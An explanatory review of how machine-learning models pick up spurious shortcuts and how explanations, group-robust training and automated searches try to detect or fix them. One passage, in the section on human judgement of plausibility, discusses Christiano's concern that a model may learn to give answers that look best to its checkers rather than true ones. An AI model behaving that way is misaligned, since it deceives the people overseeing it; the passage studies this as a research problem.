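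In one study, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier was right about eight of the animals, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

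This is a large improvement, but some of it might have come from looking at the photographs a second time, because no comparison group did so without the maps. The two mistakes also gave the students a strong clue, and 12 of them had thought of the background before seeing any maps.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people who were not machine-learning experts. They trained two text classifiers to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For one classifier, they removed many giveaways, such as authors' names, from the training data. The other classifier did better on held-out posts (94.0 per cent compared with 88.6) but worse on websites about religion (57.3 per cent compared with 69.0). People who saw which words had influenced each prediction were good at choosing the classifier that would do better in the real world.

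In another experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words it shouldn't use. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, participants in an earlier study had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing its serious problems. The highlighted words therefore seem to have helped.

### Predicting what the model will do

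Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky test with separate groups of people, so that nobody saw the pictures first without maps and then with them. They recruited 1,150 people online for this and two other tasks, and about 240 per task passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps.

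The first task used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, the second used two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet. In the husky and fox tasks, the model got half of the pictures wrong, so people who just named the animal would match the model only half the time. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the model's answer in the last round.

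| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| A map unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, and SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. In support of this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

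Fel (2024), whose thesis *Sparks of Explainability* includes these experiments, concludes that pixel maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. However, the participants only had to predict the model's answers, not say what was wrong with it. Colin and colleagues describe another study that asked people to identify the features that biased a model. People did no better with any of the explanations tested, including concept-based ones, than with no explanation.

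### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in both husky experiments knew about the snow and chose photographs that would reveal it. A developer who receives an unfamiliar model doesn't have this advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

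They planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, every X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

P(f(x with the signal) = c | f(x) ≠ c)

where c is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a model puts 1,000 untagged X-rays in other classes. If it moves 900 of them to "before puberty" when the researchers add the tag, its spurious score is 0.9. They counted a model as relying on a signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

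They then used three measures to assess the explanations:

- The detection measure compares the explanation for a picture that contains the signal with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high score means that the method can reveal a known shortcut.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares explanations from a normal model and a model with the shortcut, using pictures without the signal. A high score means that a user who saw only such pictures would notice nothing unusual.
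- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison using pictures with the signal. A high score means that the normal model may also appear to use the signal.

The scores for pixel maps measure visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On the bone-age X-rays, four mapping methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for detecting the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur.

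The maps also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it. This table shows how closely they resembled the ideal map, which highlights only the tag:

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, normal model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
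| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the scores were nearly the same whether or not the model relied on the tag, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about the model.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert someone who saw only pictures without the tag. But three of the four methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on the bone-age X-rays, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps from the two models looked different. Maps from two normal models might also differ, however, and a developer with only one model has no other maps to compare.

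Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The scores also produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores could not distinguish a model with a shortcut from a normal one.

Influential training examples could reveal all three signals, but only if the user chose a test picture that contained the signal and noticed that the top-ranked training pictures contained it too. A common check is whether the top-ranked pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Models with the shortcut did better on this check, so passing it could give a developer false confidence.

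### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose who would receive a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, influential training examples or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

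| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants did not clearly reject the models with shortcuts unless they were warned, whichever explanation they saw. Even then, they clearly rejected them only when they had concept scores and the signal was visible.

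The maps and concept scores may still have made some unwarned people more cautious, since their median rating for the shortcut models was 3, compared with 4 among people who saw no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure about a model might still use it. A low rating also doesn't show that someone has found the shortcut, because people can distrust a model for other reasons.

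### Do the explanations contain the answer anyway?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't fairly compare different kinds of explanation. In a test with invented pixel maps, a perfect set scored 1.000 on the detection measure, but maps of random noise scored 0.965. This is a serious problem for the measures, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

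They propose testing whether a classifier can tell from an explanation that a model has a shortcut. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 82 per cent with the perfect maps and 51 per cent with the noise, so this test does distinguish them.

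The classifier did better than chance for every method and signal when given real explanations of models trained on simple computer-generated shapes. On one dataset, it classified 99 to 100 per cent of pixel maps correctly. It did almost as well on maps of pictures that contained no signal and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would help a person.

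These results are compatible with what Adebayo and colleagues found about people. The classifier was trained on explanations from many models whose status the researchers already knew, and these models relied on the same signal as the ones in the test. A developer with a single unfamiliar model has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the information in the explanations, and they recommend looking for ways to extract it.

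### Newer studies

More explanation can make people less critical of a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Participants saw eight candidates, along with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful information. For example, some were told that the model was 93.7 per cent accurate, but not that predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 per cent accurate.

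Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully. Race and gender are easy to understand, but participants also saw details such as grades that could plausibly have explained the predictions. The study shows how badly explanations can mislead people. It doesn't show how well they can work, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the rule.

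Locating a planted signal is also easier than getting a person to recognise it as a problem. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a method that highlights influential moments in a recording. When a model for recognising emotions in speech had learned to rely on planted coughs, the method located them with an average AUC of 0.92. But in one example, it gave some importance to the cough even when explaining a model trained on the original recordings. A developer who saw the cough highlighted would have to decide whether the model had learned a shortcut or was just reacting to an unfamiliar sound.

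*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses models that first identify understandable concepts and then predict the label from them. In a bird classifier, for example, an expert on birds can remove any concepts that describe the background. This should be easier than thinking of every possible shortcut in advance, since the expert only has to recognise a concept that doesn't belong. It can still fail if the concepts are hard to interpret, or if a spurious concept looks medically or scientifically plausible.

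Few of these studies tested people with expert knowledge of what the images showed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The experiment measured diagnosis, so it doesn't show how well the surgeons could find shortcuts.

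### Visibility and knowing what to look for

People are most likely to find a shortcut if they can see the spurious feature and already suspect it. The graduate students in the wolf experiment found the shortcut without being warned about snow, but it helped that snow is easy to see and name, that the model had made two revealing mistakes, and that the researchers asked them directly how the model told the animals apart.

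A background blur is much harder to find, even though people can see it once someone points it out. If a map highlights the background, the model could be using the blur, the colour or the objects there. Compression marks and other camera traces are harder still to find, because people may see nothing unusual even in the area the map highlights.

Knowing what to look for also helps a developer choose which pictures to examine. If 1 per cent of X-rays carry a hospital tag, a developer who inspects maps for 50 random X-rays has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a tag. A developer who already suspects the tag can select 50 tagged X-rays and, as Adebayo and colleagues advise, make the maps for the class that the tag might indicate.

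But a developer who suspects the tag can test for it without a map, by adding the tag to 100 X-rays and counting how many predictions change, as in the spurious score. This also avoids the false alarms, because adding the tag will rarely change the predictions of a model that ignores it. The developer must first suspect the right feature, though, which is harder than running the test.

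## How can one test whether a correlation will carry over?

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can add the tag to X-rays and see whether the predictions change. Other tests work when nobody suspects a particular feature, or when the developer wants to know how a model will do somewhere else. Roughly from weakest to strongest, developers can score the model separately on each combination of label and suspected feature, test it on a source left out of training, collect test data from a new source, or edit only the suspected feature. Editing gives the clearest evidence of what a model relies on, but only data from elsewhere can show whether the correlation holds there.

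### Scoring each group separately

Suppose a developer tests a husky classifier on 1,000 photographs in which the background usually matches the breed:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies on snow | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Huskies on grass | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Other dogs on grass | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Other dogs on snow | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

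The average accuracy is 97 per cent, but the worst-group accuracy is only 40 per cent. The average hides this because the background is misleading in only 4 per cent of the photographs. Even if the model got all 40 of these wrong, its average accuracy would still be 95 per cent.

These scores suggest that the model relies on snow, but they don't prove it. The huskies on grass might have thinner summer coats, and the other dogs on snow might be mostly malamutes, which look like huskies. A model that used only the coat could then make the same mistakes.

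Small groups also give imprecise scores. With 20 photographs, a score of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and halving that error would take 80. The lowest score among many small groups tends to understate the model's accuracy. If a model's true accuracy were 90 per cent on each of 64 groups, and each group had 20 examples, the lowest measured score would be 70 per cent or less about half the time.

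Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds pictures themselves, so they could avoid tiny test groups by putting half of each kind of bird on land and half on water in the test set. Most developers can't do this. For example, dataset D has no huskies on grass, so a developer who had only D couldn't test a model on them.

### Holding out a whole source

A developer with data from several hospitals can train on all but one and test on the one left out, as Zech and colleagues did with Indiana. The developer doesn't need to suspect a particular feature beforehand, because everything that differs between the hospitals changes at once. For the same reason, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which difference caused it.

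A good score at one hospital is weak evidence about others. Suppose a model would fail at a share s of all hospitals, and the developer tests it at k hospitals chosen at random. The probability that it passes at every one is

(1 − s)ᵏ

A model that would fail at 90 per cent of hospitals still has a 10 per cent chance of passing at one chosen at random. If a model would fail at 26 per cent of hospitals, its chance of passing at all ten chosen at random is about 5 per cent. Testing more patients at the same hospital doesn't reduce these chances.

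The sources must also differ in whether the correlation holds. *UNMASK* reports tests of BERT trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. BERT scored 80.1 per cent on SNLI, a similar collection from another project, but only 52.4 per cent on HANS, the test in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen made word overlap misleading. Guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS. *UNMASK* notes that text datasets often share biases because their creators gave annotators similar instructions. A developer who tested only on SNLI could easily have missed BERT's reliance on word overlap.

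### Collecting data from a new source

Collecting new data lets the developer choose what changes. Someone who suspects that a model relies on snow to recognize huskies can photograph huskies on grass, and a hospital can scan ill and healthy patients on the same machine. If the hospital assigned patients to its scanners at random, the scanner would be unrelated to illness except by chance.

Testing whether a correlation will carry over can take a fair amount of data. A developer would need about 140 photographs with each background to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. Data from the place where people will use the model are especially valuable because they also show whether the correlation currently holds there.

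### Editing only the suspected feature

Scoring groups and sources means comparing different examples, which may differ in many ways. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an example and leaves the rest alone. The effect on the model is the average of

P(label | edited example) − P(label | original example)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the label. The spurious score for X-rays with an added tag works in much the same way. Editing can even expose a shortcut learned from dataset D, because a developer can cut out the huskies and paste them onto grass.

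An edit can change more than the developer intended. For example, a pasted dog may have an unnaturally sharp outline. Developers can also use edits to learn what a model relies on, but not whether it will be as informative in new data. A model might depend heavily on the presence of a chest tube, which could be just as informative at the next hospital, so the developer still needs data from that hospital to know whether accuracy will fall.

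### Automated search in text

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates the search for suspected spurious correlations and the editing. A language model reads training texts in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can run, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains "never". Another language model checks the rules against examples and sends faulty rules back for correction.

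The program splits a sample of 5,000 examples into two parts and runs every rule on both. It looks for rules that correlate with a label in one part, correcting for the number of rules tried, and keeps those that also correlate with that label in the other part. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.

GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct answer. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

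On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation, two already known to researchers. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, so a search of the data alone would have ranked it as a serious problem, but neither model relied on it.

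In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, the search recovered six of the eight demographic identities that the dataset's creators had marked by hand. A simpler search for the ten most predictive single words found only insults.

The program found no shortcuts in BERT's judgements of film reviews, although patterns such as sentiment words correlated strongly with the labels. *UNMASK* treats this as a success, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they might replace "wonderful" with "superb", and a model that merely counted positive words would also pass.

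Human reviewers checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. The search also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a rule, such as topic or style.

### Automated search in image models

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, published in October, describe a search for vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a query. One program writes a caption for every image in a collection, and another extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. SPELUNKA then compares how often each one appears among the model's top-ranked images and in the whole collection:

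Δ = share of top-ranked images − share of all images

For example, when the model AIMv2 ranked images for the query "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points larger among the top images than in the whole collection. The share of smiling people was 12.3 points larger.

Mistakes in the captions don't necessarily invalidate the comparison. Suppose the captioner mentions a smile in 70 per cent of pictures that show one and 10 per cent of those that don't. If smiles appear in 40 per cent of all images and 60 per cent of the top ones, the captions will mention them in 34 and 46 per cent. The measured difference is 12 points instead of 20, but it has the right sign. Parent and colleagues prove that the sign is right on average if the captioner detects the feature better than chance. Their proof assumes that its error rates are the same in both sets of images. If the captioner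 were more likely to mention a smile in the kind of picture that the other model ranks highly, the captions could show a difference where there was none.

Parent and colleagues repeated the query on a second collection of faces to see whether the associations would carry over. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction, but many were weaker. For one model, the excess of shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

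They also tested whether SPELUNKA's features could predict which images a model would place in its top 5 per cent. With 16 features, the average AUC was 0.93. For pictures of jewellery it was also 0.93, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for four other methods. But with only two features the AUC was 0.56, little better than guessing, and three of the other methods did better.

These results show that the features are associated with the model's ranking, but not that they cause it. On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted words such as "ocean" and "trees", so it can identify the relevant backgrounds, but this doesn't show that a model uses them to classify birds. Parent and colleagues say that a person still has to judge whether an association matters.

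### Sparse autoencoders

Some researchers search inside the model instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. A common version minimises

‖a − Df‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where a is the model's activity, f the activity of the units, D the matrix that converts it back, and λ the strength of the pressure to keep units inactive. Ideally, each unit represents one recognisable concept, and a developer might notice that a "snow" unit contributes to the prediction "husky".

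*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results with sparse autoencoders. In one study, called Sieve, adjusting units for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved a model's performance on programming tasks that used such expressions. In another, a unit associated with refusing requests in chat data did not work the same way on ordinary web text. The units that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its training data. Neither study tested whether the method can reveal an unknown shortcut.

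A unit's meaning can also be ambiguous. Lee and colleagues imagine a dataset of sentences in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that responds to these sentences could represent the profession or the gender, and one can tell which only by testing it on different sentences. Similarly, a "husky" unit found with dataset D might respond to the snow instead of the dog.

### Training for the worst group

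If a developer knows the spurious feature, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) can train the model to do well even where the correlation fails. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while Group DRO chooses

θ* = the θ that minimises the largest L_g(θ) over all groups g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Suppose 96 per cent of the photographs fit the snow rule. One model has a loss of 0.02 on these and 1.5 on the exceptions, for an average of about 0.08. Another has a loss of 0.1 on both. Ordinary training prefers the first model, but Group DRO prefers the second because its largest loss is 0.1 instead of 1.5. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses as it goes.

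Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO with standard settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, Group DRO reached 86.7 per cent and ordinary training only 37.8.

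They also compared Group DRO with upweighting, which makes every group equally common during training. After tuning each method, they measured these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, which for Waterbirds had balanced backgrounds. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder if the validation data were as skewed as the training set.

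### Keeping what is stable across sources

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between sources instead of labelled groups. It splits the model into a part Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. Training chooses both to minimise

Σ L_e(w ∘ Φ)

over all sources e, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every source separately. This should exclude features whose relation to the label changes.

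*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a common test with coloured digits. The colour matches the label 90 per cent of the time in one training source and 80 per cent in the other. If the shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time in both, then by the earlier formula for weighting features, ln(q/(1 − q)), the best weight for shape is 1.1 in both sources. The best weight for colour is 2.2 in one source and 1.4 in the other. Since no single weight for colour is best in both, the condition rules out colour.

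Ordinary training would follow the colour, which is right more often than the shape, and accuracy would collapse if that correlation reversed.

Checking the condition exactly is difficult, so the practical version multiplies the model's scores by a number c, and adds a penalty

λ Σ (∂L_e / ∂c)², evaluated at c = 1

The penalty is large if making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss in some source.

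If the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in both sources, nothing in the data would lead invariant risk minimisation to reject colour. The method can also reject an intended feature. In the earlier two-hospital example, a lung shadow meant an 84 per cent chance of illness at one hospital and 14 per cent at the other, because the hospitals had different shares of ill patients. No classifier based on the shadow alone could therefore be best at both. Giving the ill and healthy groups equal weight within each hospital would fix this, since the shadow would then mean an 89 per cent chance of illness at both.

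### When the groups are unknown

Group DRO protects only the groups the developer has defined. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is always some group whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the worst of the remaining groups, or Group DRO can produce a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group.

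The theorem doesn't show that this harm is common. Gourabathina and colleagues ran experiments on CivilComments and chest X-rays in which they revealed only some of the relevant groups. Group DRO still had a worst-group accuracy 15 to 28 points higher than ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation did about as well on those datasets, but on records of heart patients its worst-group accuracy was 44.8 per cent when the researchers revealed only the patients' ages, compared with 91.1 per cent for ordinary training.

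Rough guesses about the groups can help too. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels in CelebA with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO was 78.9 per cent accurate on the worst of the original groups, not far below the 86.7 per cent it reached with the gender labels.

Newer methods try to work without hand-labelled groups. Gourabathina and colleagues' MARLA concentrates on examples where an ordinary model gives the correct label a low probability, and learns a small correction for them. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1 to 90.1 per cent. On the heart patients it gained only 0.9 points, within the margin of error. With Just Train Twice, another method that retrains on a model's mistakes, accuracy on the heart patients fell from 93.3 to 67.2 per cent.

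*UNMASK* can also use its rules to define groups. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the same as an earlier result with hand-labelled groups. Methods like these still need exceptions to the correlation in the data, and dataset D has none.

### Does special training beat ordinary training?

New training methods often look better than they are because researchers tune them more carefully than ordinary training. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite a 2020 comparison in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning. A 2023 study by Joshi and colleagues found the same. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone could shift accuracy by about 31 points.

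A special method's advantage over ordinary training can also shrink with more data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a version of the coloured-digit test in which invariant risk minimisation scored 72.0 per cent with 500 training examples, against 69.0 for ordinary training. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.0 and 90.0. Both differences are about the size of the typical variation between runs.

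These findings are consistent with the large gains from Group DRO. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, methods that use groups do well when the spurious feature is simple and changes strongly between sources, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. The sources in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection, tend to differ in subtler and more complex ways. A developer who has identified one strong shortcut therefore has more reason to use a special method than a developer who only expects the data to change somehow.

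*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that use unlabelled data from the new source. On Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured digits, several did worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes this to the methods making the two sources look alike overall, which in Waterbirds can mean matching the backgrounds instead of the birds.

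### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

The best method often differs from one benchmark to another. Bell and colleagues compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings. *UNMASK* found a similar reversal between two text tasks. The method that most improved BERT's score on HANS, from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, did worse on CivilComments than retraining the last layer.

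Bell and colleagues argue that a useful benchmark must meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than others, different methods should get different scores, and similar benchmarks should rank the methods similarly. To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = ln[P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)]

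Both probabilities refer to the worst group in the test data. The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups, so K is high if discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The results on Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore probably disagree because NICO++ is hard for reasons other than the shortcut.

The ImageNetBG benchmark met none of the three conditions. MultiNLI did not agree with similar benchmarks, which makes it weaker evidence for methods such as Group DRO. Bell and colleagues point out that MultiNLI's creators never intended it as a test of spurious correlations.

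*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that the group labels in standard image datasets don't capture all the spurious correlations in them, so a model with a high worst-group score may still rely on another shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that most benchmarks cover a narrow task with groups known in advance. It introduced a broader test for vision-language models, and the best model at the time scored only 37.9 per cent.

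Bell and colleagues suggest that developers choose a method by calculating K for their own data and using whichever method worked best on the benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but on those five it beat the usual choice by only 0.2 to 2.2 points. Calculating K also requires group labels, so it can't help with a feature that nobody has suspected.

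## Can human judgement of plausibility be built into training?

People reject the snow rule because they find it implausible, but nothing in training on dataset D leads a model to reject it. In 2020 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued that neural networks in general have this problem. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review from 2022, he treats a network's tendency to learn some rules more readily than others as its prior. He calls this prior "wrong" because it doesn't reflect what people believe. In the max-margin example, recording the background on a smaller scale changed which feature the classifier relied on, but a person's beliefs about huskies wouldn't depend on the scale.

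Christiano was mainly worried about questions whose answers nobody can check. A model trained on checkable questions and then asked these could have learned to give the true answer, or to give the answer that looks best to the people checking. The two rarely differ in training, so looking right is a spurious feature that predicts the reward about as well as being right. Christiano argued that giving the answer that looks best may be the simpler rule, which would make a network more likely to learn it.

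### Learning the prior

Christiano's proposed solution goes by two names, learning the prior and imitative generalisation. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained it using dataset D and the second dataset, D', in which some huskies stand on grass. The first step is to search for a description z of how to label the photographs that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the description before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they give to the correct label for photograph xᵢ if they assume the description is true, and the sum covers all of D.

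Suppose people give each correct label a probability of 0.99 when they use either the coat or the snow description, and 0.5 when they use one that only says how common huskies are. With invented priors and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Description | Human prior | Log prior | Log likelihood of D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −10.1 | −17.0 |
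| A husky picture is mostly white at the bottom | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −10.1 | −23.9 |
| Half of the pictures show huskies | 1 in 2 | −0.7 | −693.1 | −693.8 |

The coat description is chosen because it fits the data as well as the snow description and people find it more plausible. People then use it to label a random sample of D', even if they have never heard of huskies. Developers train a model to imitate those labels and run it on the rest of D'. The sample comes from D', so the model faces no distribution shift, and it includes huskies on grass, the exceptions that D lacked. The network's prior still affects how it generalises between labelled examples, and it could make rare mistakes that never showed up in the sample.

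The method is meant for datasets too large for anyone to learn from directly, perhaps with billions of examples. It wouldn't be needed for dogs, since a breed guide would be enough. A person would only have to consider the description and one example at a time. Other models would learn to predict people's answers, because the search would need far more judgements than people could make.

The human prior enters the formula only once, while every photograph adds a term to the sum. Suppose the coat is sometimes hard to see, so people who use the coat description typically give the correct label a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99. The coat description's total then falls to −27.1, below that of the snow description. With 10,000 photographs, people would have to consider the coat description more than 10⁴⁴ times as plausible as the snow description for it to have the higher total. The method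 therefore works best when the intended feature predicts the label about as well as the spurious one. If the spurious feature predicts the training labels better, the method can still choose it for that reason, as ordinary training does.

### Can people judge the descriptions?

One objection is that people are bad at assigning priors, even to simple claims, which is partly why we need science. Supporters reply that there is no better source than a person with good tools and advice, who could always adopt the network's prior if they decided it was better. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would rather rely on the network's prior, but it doesn't show that the human prior is good enough.

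Long descriptions are harder to judge. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and people are 99 per cent sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the statements are instead either all true or all false, the probability is 0.99. To judge z as a whole, people would need to know how the statements depend on one another, but they can only think about a few at a time.

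Checking the statements in small groups doesn't solve this, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" are each true half the time. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is "the roll is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true at once, so someone who saw only the pairs couldn't tell whether all three statements can be true together.

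Words may also be the wrong medium. Most people can recognise a breed after seeing a few examples, but would struggle to write instructions that let a stranger do it. Adding diagrams might help. Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what each part detects, such as ears or a fluffy coat. But the snow detector could have the note "husky detector", and the network would fit D just as well. A careful reader might notice that this part responds without any sign of ears or fur, but only if the notes on the other parts are correct. People also often fail to find shortcuts using current explanations.

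Christiano later moved away from treating z as a huge text that another model would summarise, and towards a z that resembles the structure of the original network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then amount to interpreting a trained network, which is itself a difficult problem.

Even a short, clear description can be convincing but wrong. The clinicians who associated unusual eyes with suspiciousness would have given that rule a high prior. "Diseased tissue is slightly bluer" would sound sensible to someone who didn't know that the laboratory had stained the positive slides differently. If that rule fitted the data, the search could select it, and people would then apply it to the new slides. The search may even make such errors more likely, because it looks for the most plausible rule that fits the data.

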